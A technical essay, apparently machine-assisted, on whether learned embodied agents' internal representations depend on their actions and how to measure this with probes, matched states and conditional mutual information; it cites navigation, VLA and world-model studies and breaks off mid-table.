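# Action-dependent perception in learned embodied AI agents: whether it occurs and how to measure it

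## What does it mean for a representation to depend on action?

An embodied agent is a learned system that controls a physical or simulated body and whose actions change what it senses next. Examples include a delivery robot and a program that steers a character through a video game. An image classifier is not an embodied agent, because the label it returns for one picture has no effect on the next picture it receives. An embodied agent's actions might also affect how its network represents what it senses. For example, the network might represent a door one way when the agent drives towards it and another way when the agent turns, or it might represent the door the same way whatever the agent is doing.

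Suppose a small wheeled robot with a camera is facing a door at the end of a corridor. Its policy, the learned rule that turns what it has sensed into its next action, such as "drive forward" or "turn left", is a neural network. At each moment, the network holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its hidden state, which include any memory it carries forward. To test whether the hidden state contains a fact such as the distance to the door, researchers record it many times alongside the true distance and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict the distance from the hidden state. If the probe does well on new recordings, the hidden state contains that information, but this doesn't show that the robot uses it.

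*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes a minimal case, a simulated agent with no vision. The agent received its position and heading relative to its starting point, plus the location of a goal. It moved through replicas of real houses in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of ten degrees, and reached the goal 95% of the time in houses it had not been trained in. It had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its hidden state detected with 98% accuracy whether its last action had ended in a collision (chance was 50%). To register a collision, the network had to combine a command with a change of position that did not match it.

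A representation is action-dependent when an agent's internal code for something it senses differs with its past, planned or available actions while the thing sensed stays the same. Testing for this requires matched states, which are recordings in which the world and the sensory input are identical and only the action context differs, meaning the action that the agent is taking, has just taken or plans to take. For example, a robot could be recorded twice on the same spot with the same pixels coming in, once just after rolling forward and once just after finishing a turn.

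### Four claims that share a phrase

The claim that perception depends on action can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often supports none of the others.

Saying that a representation depends on action may mean that the agent acquired it by acting, as when a robot learns about doors by driving at them. This describes the agent's training and leaves open how the finished network works. After training, the network could respond to a picture of a door exactly as one trained on somebody else's footage would. Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment is relevant to this kind of dependence because the kittens in it needed to move themselves to learn to see a drop.

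A representation may depend on action in the sense that the network groups its inputs by the action they call for. An open door and an empty stretch of corridor look different, but both call for driving forward, so a network might represent them in nearly the same way. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) define two situations as having "policy symmetry" if a given policy chooses the same action in both. They trained two networks, identical up to the output stage, on the same maze with different learning algorithms. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, produced similar representations for places that shared a best action. DQN, which learns how much reward each action will bring, produced similar representations for places in equivalent positions in the maze. Neither network had a memory or received its own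 past actions as input, so a network can group inputs by the next action even when its previous action can affect the representation only through the current image.

A stronger claim is that the representation of the same input changes with the action just taken or planned. For example, the numbers that represent a door would differ after a turn, even if the pixels were the same. Wijmans and colleagues selected the ten neurons, out of 3,072, that were most informative about collisions. The agent's recorded states fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns. These clusters do not establish that the representation of the same input depends on action, because the agent's position and heading readings also change differently after a step than after a turn.

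The remaining claim is that the representation changes with the body and the actions available to it, even if nothing moves. If a wide crate is bolted onto the robot, it can no longer drive through the door, even though the door looks the same pixel for pixel. If the robot is given an arm, it can open a closed door that it couldn't open before.

### What does not count

In almost any embodied agent, the hidden state changes when the agent acts, because acting changes the input. When a robot turns, for example, a door sweeps across the image and blurs. The resulting change in hidden state does not show that the representation depends on action. If a phone running an image classifier were strapped to the robot, the classifier's internal activity would also differ between driving and turning, although the classifier has no actions.

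Layers near the output must carry the chosen action, because the network computes the action from them. A probe that decodes "turn left" from the last layer has therefore only recovered the network's output.

A subtler version of the same mistake can occur anywhere in the network. Suppose half of the hidden state codes the distance to the door and the other half codes the last action. The hidden state as a whole then changes with every action, and any measure of overall similarity will detect the change. But the code for the door stays the same, so a distance probe trained on recordings of driving will work just as well on recordings of turning. Training a probe in one action context and testing it in another is called cross-action decoding. It distinguishes cases where the network only holds the action somewhere from cases where the action alters how the network codes the door, though the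 statistics need care.

### How an action gets into the network

Some networks cannot show the effect of a past action on matched inputs, and it helps to see why. A feedforward policy computes its hidden state *h* from the current input *o* alone:

h = f(o)

If a network computes its hidden state *h* from the input *o* alone, the same *o* gives the same *h*, whatever the robot did beforehand. A past action can affect *h* only through its effects on the input, such as motion blur or a door that has shifted in the frame. Some game-playing agents receive the last few frames together, which lets the network detect motion, but identical sequences of frames still give identical hidden states. Planned actions can't make *h* differ either, since identical hidden states give identical choices, or identical probabilities over choices. A matched-states test on such a network must therefore return zero,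 so it is useful only as a check that the matching worked.

The most direct way to change this is to feed the previous action back in. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of doing so in recurrent networks, whose state at one step feeds into the next. Write *x* for the current observation joined to the previous state, *a* for the previous action and σ for a function that squashes each number into a fixed range. The additive design computes the new state as

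s = σ(Wx + Va + b)

and the multiplicative design, where the agent has a fixed list of actions, amounts to

s = σ(Wₐx)

In the additive design, the action adds the same term, *Va*, whatever the camera shows, and the weights *W* on the door's pixels never change. In the multiplicative design, every action has its own weight matrix, so the door's pixels pass through different weights after a turn than after a step forward. This builds in action-dependence, though training could still leave the matrices nearly alike. The additive design can also produce some action-dependence through its squashing function, so the design alone doesn't determine how much a representation depends on action. The multiplicative design also needs many more parameters. For a network sized for Atari games, with 18 actions, Schlegel and colleagues put it at 38 million, compared with 2 million for the additive design.

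In neuroscience, an efference copy is a copy of the motor command that reaches the systems that process sensation. Designers of artificial agents have borrowed the idea. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), a mechanical delay can hold up the agent's commands and a recovery period can discard them. Its designers therefore added the sideways command currently in force to its eight other inputs, so that it would not have to work out its own motor state from delayed observations. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agent also received its previous action, encoded as 32 of the 160 numbers that entered its memory at each step.

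In animals, however, an efference copy often helps remove the effects of action from perception. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), it enables the brain to weaken or cancel the sensations that the animal's own movement produces, so that external events stand out. A robot's network could likewise use its action input to subtract the effect of the turn from the image and produce a steadier code for the door. Finding an action input in the design therefore shows only that the code could depend on action, not that it does.

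A recurrent network that receives only observations can still infer the robot's actions by comparing successive observations. For example, it can infer that the robot turned left because a door shifted right in the image. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them from recent observations. In two simple navigation tasks, the agents that had to infer their actions performed comparably to those that knew them.

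The inference fails when observations do not reveal which move the agent made. Schlegel and colleagues built a T-shaped maze in which the agent drives forward or turns, and in which many different views produce the same reading. Recurrent networks without action input could not learn it, but networks with the additive input also failed within the 300,000 training steps, which weakens the evidence that action input is what matters. Networks with the multiplicative input did best. How much an agent needs its own actions as input also depends on the task. In the original maze, where the agent moves by compass direction and only has to remember a cue from the start, a network with no action input did at least as well as any other.

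Many policies compute probabilities over actions and then sample one. Memory can hold the probabilities but not the sampled action, so a network without action input has no record of what the robot did until the next observation arrives.

Action also shapes the network during training. The early layers that process the image are usually also used to choose the action, so training adjusts them to improve that choice. In Halvagal and colleagues' PPO network, one set of layers fed both the action output and an estimate of future reward. The training signal from the action output dominated, and the resulting representations followed the best action. This can also happen in feedforward policies, which explains how they can group inputs by action without any record of past actions.

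The crate on the robot can change the network's hidden state for the door only if a sensor registers the crate, the network has a memory of getting stuck, or someone retrains the weights.

### Where the question comes from

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001) that seeing is a way of acting. They called the regular relation between an action and the change in sensation it produces a sensorimotor contingency. For example, the pattern on the retina expands when a person walks forward and contracts when they walk backward. Hearing follows different rules, and blinking does not affect it as it does vision. On this theory, seeing consists in having mastered the sensorimotor contingencies of vision.

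They also apply the idea to straight lines. If the eye moves along a straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, however badly the optics distort the image or the nerve scrambles it. A brain could therefore detect straightness from how movement affects the signal, without first correcting the image.

The theory doesn't obviously predict a different code for the door after every action. The rule for straightness is about movements, but it stays the same before and after any particular movement. Roboticists who have taken up the theory look for such constants. Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, simulated an agent that began with uninterpreted sensations, learned how each of its movements changed them, and used those predictions to recover how the movements combine.

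O'Regan and Noë also held that the outside world serves as its own representation, and some researchers even doubt that such agents need internal representations at all. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that "the world is its own best model" and early programs that behaved competently without an explicit model of the world. A probe may still find information about doors in such an agent, because something in its network has to respond to them. The dispute is then over whether that information counts as a representation.

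An influential biological example comes from Atsushi Iriki's group, which taught macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from parietal neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near it. *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996) reported that the neurons' visual receptive fields, the regions of space where an object makes them fire, grew during tool use to include the whole rake or the newly reachable space. The monkeys took two weeks to learn the skill, but *Tools for the body (schema)* (Maravita and Iriki, 2004) describes the change in the neurons after five minutes of raking. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the change faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

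*Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons* (Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2001) reports that the neurons' receptive fields expanded only when the monkeys intended to fetch food with the rake, not when they merely held it. Because the monkeys had the same rake in the same hand in both cases, this comes close to a matched-states comparison in a living brain, though the researchers inferred the intention from behaviour.

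It is less certain what the neurons code. Iriki's group concluded that the brain had absorbed the rake into its body schema, its running record of the body's shape and posture. A later review, *Tool-use*, favours the reading that the neurons track the space within reach, which the rake enlarges. This fits well with some neurons with touch fields around the shoulder, whose visual fields expanded from the space the arm could reach to the space the rake could reach. The finding also does not separate two of the four claims, because a rake changes the actions available and raking is itself a recent or intended action. Availability alone does not seem sufficient, since the visual fields did not expand when a monkey merely held the rake, even though it could have used it.

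Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, an essay posted in October 2025, turns this history into a contrast testable in machines. On the traditional view, Pak writes, the mind constructs representations of objects from sensory information, and these should generalise across action contexts. In the robot, a probe that reads the door's distance during driving should therefore keep working during turns. Pak also allows the traditional view's representations to depend on internal states of the brain. Since a motor plan is an internal state, dependence on one is compatible with the traditional view, but a failure to generalise across action contexts would count against it.

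Pak then asserts that artificial agents optimised for a task, without additional assumptions, converge on action-specific representations of what they sense. The essay gives no citation for this claim, and "action-specific" is ambiguous. If it means that representations are grouped by the action called for, Halvagal and colleagues' DQN network is a counterexample to any general rule, since it solved the maze but organised its codes mainly by something else. If it means that the code for the same door changes with what the robot has just done, the test is cross-action decoding on matched states. A single failed probe would not refute the traditional view, because that view requires a stable code for the door somewhere in the network, but not in every layer.

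## Why might training tie perception to action?

Pak offered no argument that agents trained on a task converge on action-specific representations. Other researchers have proved results that bear on this claim, but they give it mixed support. A policy can discard much of the information about the world and still choose the right action, but an agent that can reach many different goals must represent what its actions do.

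### What a policy can ignore

A policy has to distinguish two inputs only if they require different actions. If the wheeled robot's only task is to reach the end of the corridor, it can represent a closed door and a bare wall the same way, because it drives past both.

Researchers formalize a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward r(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probability P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that this action leads to state *s′*. Halvagal and colleagues define three ways in which two states, *s* and *t*, can be equivalent.

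Policy symmetry, which we have already met, can be written in terms of the policy π:

π(s) = π(t)

Bisimulation depends on consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both, and is equally likely in both to lead into any given group *C* of bisimilar states:

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), summing over the states s′ in C

An MDP homomorphism also depends on consequences, but it allows the actions to swap names. It uses a transformation *g*, such as a reflection, that sends each state to a state and each action to an action. The transformation is a symmetry of the task if it preserves all the probabilities and rewards:

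P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

Two states are then equivalent if the transformation turns one into the other.

Halvagal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a world of four squares, where the agent gets a reward for reaching the top-right one. If the agent tries to move past the outer edge, it stays where it is.

| Square | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
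| Bottom left | top left | bottom right | stays | stays |
| Bottom right | goal | stays | stays | bottom left |
| Top left | stays | goal | bottom left | stays |
| Top right (goal) | stays | stays | bottom right | top left |

The bottom-right and top-left squares are both one step from the goal. The homomorphism makes them equivalent, but only by relabelling their actions too. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from the bottom left to the goal swaps the two squares. If "up" also swaps with "right" and "down" with "left", each square's row in the table becomes the other's. Without the relabelling, the squares are not bisimilar, because going up reaches the goal from the bottom-right square but hits the edge from the top-left one. They are also not policy-symmetric, because the best action is up in the bottom-right square and right in the top-left one. With the homomorphism, the agent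 has eight distinct combinations of square and action to learn about instead of sixteen.

Policy symmetry groups the squares differently. From the bottom-left square, up and right are equally good moves. If the policy goes up, that square is equivalent to the bottom-right one, although the bottom-left square is twice as far from the goal.

A network can't give the two mirror-image squares identical hidden states, because the policy would then choose the same action in both and the agent would hit the edge in one of them. The hidden states can share a code for "one step from the goal", but they must also encode which side of the diagonal the agent is on. A network that only has to choose actions can give policy-symmetric squares identical hidden states. If it also has to predict reward, it must represent the nearer and farther squares differently, which fits the difference between PPO and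 DQN in Halvagal and colleagues' maze.

These definitions show what a network could merge, not what training will make it merge. There is a proof, however, about what it must keep apart. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that works under several conditions and has to work out from experience which one it is in. Suppose that our robot sometimes carries the wide crate. Its camera image at the door is the same either way, but with the crate it should take a side passage instead of driving through. Suppose also that every good route passes this spot. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a single policy does nearly as well as possible both with and without the crate, its memory at the door must differ between the two. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions of memory states and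 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance is at least

1 − η₁ − η₂

where each η is the most that the agent falls short of the best possible performance, as a fraction of what it would lose by always choosing wrongly at the door in that condition. If both fractions are 5%, the distance is at least 0.9.

So the hidden state sometimes has to change with what the body can do, even when the camera image stays the same. But one extra number in the hidden state for whether the agent is carrying the crate would satisfy the theorem, without any change to how the agent represents the door.

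### What still images leave out

A different argument concerns learning. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that an agent cannot learn a certain kind of well-organised representation from still observations alone. They use a definition that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2018, based on transformations that change one property of the world and leave the others alone. For example, moving sideways changes an object's horizontal position but not its height or colour. A representation *f* respects these transformations if applying one of them, *g*, to a world state *w* has a matching effect on the code:

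f(g · w) = g · f(w)

The representation is also "disentangled" if each kind of transformation changes only its own part of the code.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that unordered still images are not enough to determine the matching effect. Suppose an agent can change its own colour, and the "next colour" action cycles from red to green to blue in one world but from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds can produce the same still images, so a representation that is right for only one of them fits the images equally well in both. Records of an observation, the action and the next observation distinguish the two worlds.

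Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the use of such records "interaction", but the learner doesn't have to choose the actions itself. It could use another agent's log, provided the log included the actions. A video without action labels would be enough only if the colour always stepped the same way. If the colour could also step backwards, both worlds would contain every change from one colour to another.

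Their experiment used a disc on a plane that wraps around, so a disc leaving on the right reappears on the left. A network trained on still images learned two numbers that matched the disc's horizontal and vertical position. But these numbers didn't show how a move would change them, including the jump from one edge to the other. The researchers had to train a second network on action-labelled transitions to learn that.

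The researchers also wanted a code on which every move acts linearly, as multiplication by a matrix. This takes four numbers, because a straight axis does not wrap around. Each coordinate needs two numbers to place the position on a circle, and each move rotates the circle by a fixed angle. The still-image network used only two of the four numbers it was given, but a network trained on transitions, with one trainable matrix for each action, learned the four-number code.

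The agent needs data about actions to learn its code for the disc's position, but the code does not depend on the action context. The network computes it from the current image alone, so a given position has the same code whichever move brought the disc there. The matrices describe how one code turns into the next.

*Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) draws a similar idea about space from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that we can cancel a change of position by moving. If an object moves a metre away, we can step a metre towards it and get the original view back, but we cannot undo a change in its colour by moving.

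Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz simulated an arm that moves a camera around a room full of random objects, and a simpler agent with a sensor on a grid. A network received the current motor settings, the current sensory reading and a second set of motor settings, and had to predict the reading that the second set would produce. One part of the network turned each set of motor settings into a short code. The researchers then compared these codes with the sensor's true position, which the network had never received. They ran each simulation 50 times under each of three kinds of exploration:

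- **The surroundings moved while the sensor moved.** In the grid world, the network could not predict well and its codes had no spatial order.
- **The surroundings stayed still.** Motor settings that put the sensor in nearby places received similar codes.
- **The surroundings stayed still during each movement but shifted between movements.** The codes also reproduced the distances between positions, apart from an overall stretch or skew.

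The shifts let the agent get the same pair of readings from different pairs of motor settings. The network can then predict better if it treats those pairs of settings as movements of the same length and direction.

The room with the arm was a partial exception, because the codes captured some of the layout even when the room moved during every transition. With the arm stretched to the right, the agent never received the view from the far left of the room, so each posture had its own typical range of images, and this range varied smoothly with position. Under some conditions, therefore, an agent can learn part of the structure of space without consistent experience of what its movements do.

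The agents moved at random and had no goals, so prediction alone shaped these codes. The network learned where its own movements put the sensor, regardless of what the room contained. This is a motor code, and it does not show how an agent represents the objects it sees.

### What success at many goals implies

A policy and a model of what actions do are different things, even though one network can contain both. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, relates them through the probability of the next action *a* and the next observation *o′*, given the history *h*:

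p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

The first factor on the right is the policy, and the second is a forward model, which predicts the outcome of an action. Zhu notes that learning a policy does not necessarily involve learning an explicit world model.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn such a model if it is good enough at many multi-step goals. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is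 its failure rate.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how likely the robot is to get through a door if it drives forward from a certain spot, and the true probability is 0.7.

1. We give the robot an either-or goal. It has to try the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt, and it achieves the goal either by getting through at most *r* times or by getting through more than *r* times. It must commit to one of these with its first action.
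2. Once the robot has committed, it can only make the ten attempts and hope. To do well, it has to commit to the likelier outcome.
3. We repeat the question for every value of *r* from 0 to 10. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches seven.
4. A switch at seven tells us that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts instead of ten, the range narrows to about one percentage point.
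5. We do the same for every state, action and outcome, and end up with a full table of what the robot's actions do.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P̂ is still limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts at the door require 21 sub-goals and a hundred require 201. If the robot succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.15 with ten attempts and 0.05 with a hundred. The bound is looser in relative terms for rare events, so the agent may have learned little about them.

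The number of steps needed to reach a goal is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the recipe in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell at about the rate the theory predicts as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

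Most robots do not see the full state of the world, and many policies choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, the failure rate δ must be below one half, because an agent could achieve half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything, by always tossing a coin between the two commitments. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. In the example with a hundred attempts, the maximum error rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

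The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so only the first action requires any knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random until it has happened to make all the attempts. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looked the same could then be optimal without knowing how the world works. Cifuentes's theorem is therefore about knowledge of the world's probabilities and has little bearing on perception, since an agent can satisfy it without being able to recognise a door.

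Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to perception by using goals that do refer to observations. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain sequence of actions. For example, the robot might bet on whether it will see the inside of the room if it drives forward. Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, such as arriving at the door with the crate and without it. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet badly in at least one case. Suppose each correct bet has at least a 50% + γ chance of winning. If the memory merges such a pair in a fraction *q* of the test cases, the agent loses on average at least this share of the success it could have had:

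q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

If correct bets win at least 75% of the time and an agent's memory merges the pair in 30% of cases, the loss is at least 10%. An agent that loses less than 10% must therefore merge the pair in fewer than 30% of cases.

### Where the knowledge is

Richens and colleagues recover their model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the network. An enormous table that listed the right first action for every goal would pass the same test. We could use the table to calculate the chance of getting through the door, even though no entry would contain it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model, for example to plan.

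They add that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the network's responses across all goals, but the hidden state at one moment, while the robot pursues one goal, may contain only what matters for that goal, with the rest stored in the network's weights. A probe trained on recordings from a single task could then miss knowledge that the robot would show on another task.

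A second theorem from Yamin and colleagues, about memory, narrows this gap. They assume that an agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for a rich set of goals, including goals that test what will happen one step ahead. They prove that some decoder can then recover the approximate effects of the agent's actions from its memory. Much of this result follows directly from the assumption, since the value of an action for a one-step goal is itself a prediction about the next state. The decoder can also be any function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the simple probes researchers usually use would find this information.

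Nayebi's result has a similar limit. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, then their memories must make the same distinctions. But the agents can encode those distinctions differently, so the theorem does not determine which situations have similar codes. Real networks can also make unnecessary distinctions. A robot could use one code for the door after driving and another after turning without contradicting any theorem in this section.

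### Narrow goals and broad goals

These proofs suggest how the range of goals in training should affect an agent's representation of a door, but none of them shows whether that representation changes with the agent's last action.

An agent with a single narrow goal gains nothing from distinguishing inputs that call for the same action. We should therefore expect it to group inputs by action, especially if training adjusts its policy directly. The corridor robot should represent closed doors and bare walls similarly, and a probe of its hidden state should have trouble predicting what would happen if the robot turned and pushed.

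If an agent has many goals, the same door will call for different actions at different times, so it is useful for the agent to know what pushing the door does even when its current goal doesn't involve pushing it. A probe for that consequence should therefore work across goals, including those for which the agent drives straight past the door. The argument from symmetry also implies that if an agent learns to predict the results of labelled actions, each action should have a regular effect on its internal representation.

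Most agents will fall somewhere in between. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) includes a proof that competence at a limited set of intended outcomes implies a partial model covering the actions that serve those outcomes. A delivery robot might therefore model the effects of pushing a door in detail and the effects of pushing a bookcase hardly at all. The two patterns can also occur in one network, with reusable knowledge in the middle layers and grouping by action in the layers just before the output.

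## How can action-dependence be measured from recordings?

To find out whether a robot's internal representation of a door changes when the robot turns, researchers have to record its hidden states and compare pairs of moments that differ only in the action. An ordinary recording of an agent at work is usually unsuitable because it contains few or no such pairs.

Each of the four claims needs a different comparison:

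| Claim | What varies | What stays the same | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acquired the representation by acting | the training | the test inputs | two networks' responses |
| The network groups inputs by the action they call for | the input | the network | inputs that share a best action, against other inputs |
| The code changes with the action just taken or planned | the action context | the world, the input and the body | a probe's accuracy across action contexts |
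| The code changes with the body and available actions | the body or its options | the world, the image and the last action | a probe's accuracy across bodies |

Most of what follows concerns the effect of an action just taken or planned, because that is where it is easiest to go wrong.

### Why ordinary recordings are not enough

Suppose our robot has no memory and a deterministic policy, so the same image always leads to the same action. It turns left when the door is half a metre away and drives forward everywhere else. No amount of recording would show it doing both from the same spot. If we compared its hidden states during driving and turning, we would also be comparing different distances from the door.

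Conditional mutual information makes the problem exact. Write *S* for the situation (the world and the sensory input together), *A* for the action context and *H* for the hidden state. The conditional mutual information is the number of bits that the hidden state reveals about the action to someone who already knows the situation:

I(H; A | S) = Σ p(s, h, a) log₂ [ p(h, a | s) / ( p(h | s) p(a | s) ) ]

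The sum runs over all combinations of situation, hidden state and action. If the situation determines the action, then p(a | s) is 1 for the action that the robot takes, and p(h, a | s) equals p(h | s). The fraction is therefore 1, so its logarithm and the whole sum are 0. This is true whatever happens inside the network, so a result of zero is no evidence that the code for the door is stable.

Memory creates the opposite problem. A robot with memory can plan different actions in the same situation. If its last layers compute the action deterministically, the hidden state determines the action, so I(H; A | S) for planned actions is as high as it can be, even if the code for the door never changes. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the hidden state can determine the action in OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action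 model (VLA), which is a robot policy built from a pretrained vision-language model and further trained to output actions. When they fed stored hidden states back through its final layers, they recovered the actions that the robot had executed.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that two environments can produce identical recordings and still differ in what would happen after an action that the recorded agent never takes. Even if the agent sometimes takes every action, recordings can mislead when an unrecorded variable influences both the action and the outcome. For example, a human operator might steer the robot away from a door whenever they hear footsteps behind it. If someone then opens the door, the recordings would suggest that turning away makes doors open.

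The redundancy also affects training. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) considers a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and an inferred action. If the policy is deterministic, the current observation already determines the action, so the model can ignore the inferred action.

### Building matched states

Researchers can solve this problem by choosing the action themselves instead of letting the agent choose it. They can do this in several ways, which have different flaws.

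Researchers can save a simulator's state and return to it. Jeong and colleagues did this with a task in which a robot arm puts two mugs on two plates. From each of 404 saved states, they ran the short sequence of actions the policy chose and 31 variations on it. All 32 sequences from a given state started with the same world and camera images.

The hidden state was also the same for every sequence, however, because the network had computed it before any of them began. This design can therefore show what the hidden state contains about the effects of actions, but not whether the hidden state changes with them. A probe that ignored the actions predicted the mugs' current heights with an R² (the share of the variation that it accounts for) of 0.96 and 0.97. Its output predicted the heights after the actions less well, with an R² of only 0.64 and 0.62. Adding a term that combined the hidden state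 with the chosen actions raised these later scores to 0.95 and 0.96. The hidden state therefore contained information about what the actions would do, at least for actions resembling the policy's own.

To test the effect of a past action, we have to record after the action and undo its effect on the input. In a simulator, we could make the robot drive forward for one step, move it to a marked spot facing the door, and record its next hidden state, then repeat this with a left turn instead. The image is identical in both cases, but the robot's memory and any record of its last action differ. But the robot is never moved like this in normal operation, so a difference between the two hidden states could be a response to the mismatch between the action and the image.

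A robot can also reach the marked spot naturally by two routes, one ending with a step forward and the other with a turn. This avoids the mismatch, but the robot sees different things on each route, and its memory may differ for that reason. If both methods give the same result, neither flaw is likely to explain it.

Replay requires fewer resources. If the network receives its previous action as an input, we can run it twice from the same stored memory and on the same new image, labelling the previous action "drive forward" in one run and "turn left" in the other. The runs differ only in that label, though at least one of the labels doesn't match the action the agent actually took.

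A physical robot and its surroundings can't be restored to a saved state, so randomising actions is often the only option. Suppose a program overrides the policy on 20% of steps and picks one of four actions at random. Every action then has at least a 5% chance in every situation. The program's choices don't depend on anything in the world, so unrecorded variables, such as footsteps behind the door, can't bias comparisons among the overridden steps. But a hundred visits to the same spot give only about five overridden steps for each action.

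Yu defines a version of conditional mutual information for actions that the researcher chooses. Yu applies it to the outcomes of actions, but we can use the hidden state recorded after the action in place of the outcome. If the researcher forces each action *a* with probability ρ(*a*) in situation *s*, it is

Σ ρ(a) D( p(h | s, do(a)) ‖ p̄(h | s) ), summing over the actions

Here do(*a*) means that the researcher imposed the action, p̄ is the average distribution of hidden states across the imposed actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With two equally likely actions, the result lies between 0 and 1 bit. Because the researcher imposes the actions, a deterministic policy can't make the result zero.

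Planned actions are harder to control, because the network chooses them itself. One approach is to keep the scene the same and change the robot's instructions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with four robot models in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using ten simulated scenes with six objects each and changing only which object the instruction named. The robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model. Because a new instruction usually did not produce a new plan, it is essential to check that the network's output changed. The instruction is also an input, so a change in the hidden state could reflect only the new words. Rewording the instruction without changing the task would show how large that effect is.

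### What to record

An action might affect only some layers, and its effect might fade after a few steps, so it is best to record every layer at several moments after the action. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) feeds recorded observations through a VLA and stores the activations at each layer. If the network has a memory, it must receive the observations in order from the start of the episode, or its memory will be wrong.

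Most VLAs are transformers, which divide the image and the instruction into pieces called tokens and compute a separate list of numbers for each token. Researchers have to choose how to combine these lists for a probe. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of vision-language models, averaged them over all the input tokens. Averaging keeps the probe's input manageable, but it can hide an effect. If turning left raises one of the numbers for tokens on the left of the image and lowers it equally for tokens on the right, the average does not change.

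Jeong and colleagues kept the tokens separate, so their hidden state consisted of 56 lists of 4,096 numbers, or 229,376 in all. They compressed these to at most 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A reasonable compromise is to average the image tokens, instruction tokens and action tokens separately. The action tokens carry the robot's chosen action, so a change in them may reflect only that choice.

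### Storing an action and recoding a stimulus

Even with perfectly matched states, conditional mutual information can't distinguish a network that stores the action from one whose code for the door depends on the action. For example, a stimulus *s* could be 0 when the door is far and 1 when it is near, and an action *a* could be 0 for driving and 1 for turning. The researcher chooses both by tossing coins, so all four combinations are equally likely. One network stores the two numbers side by side. Another stores only their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same.

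| Door (s) | Action (a) | First network: (s, a) | Second network: s XOR a |
|---|---|---|---|
| far (0) | driving (0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| near (1) | driving (0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
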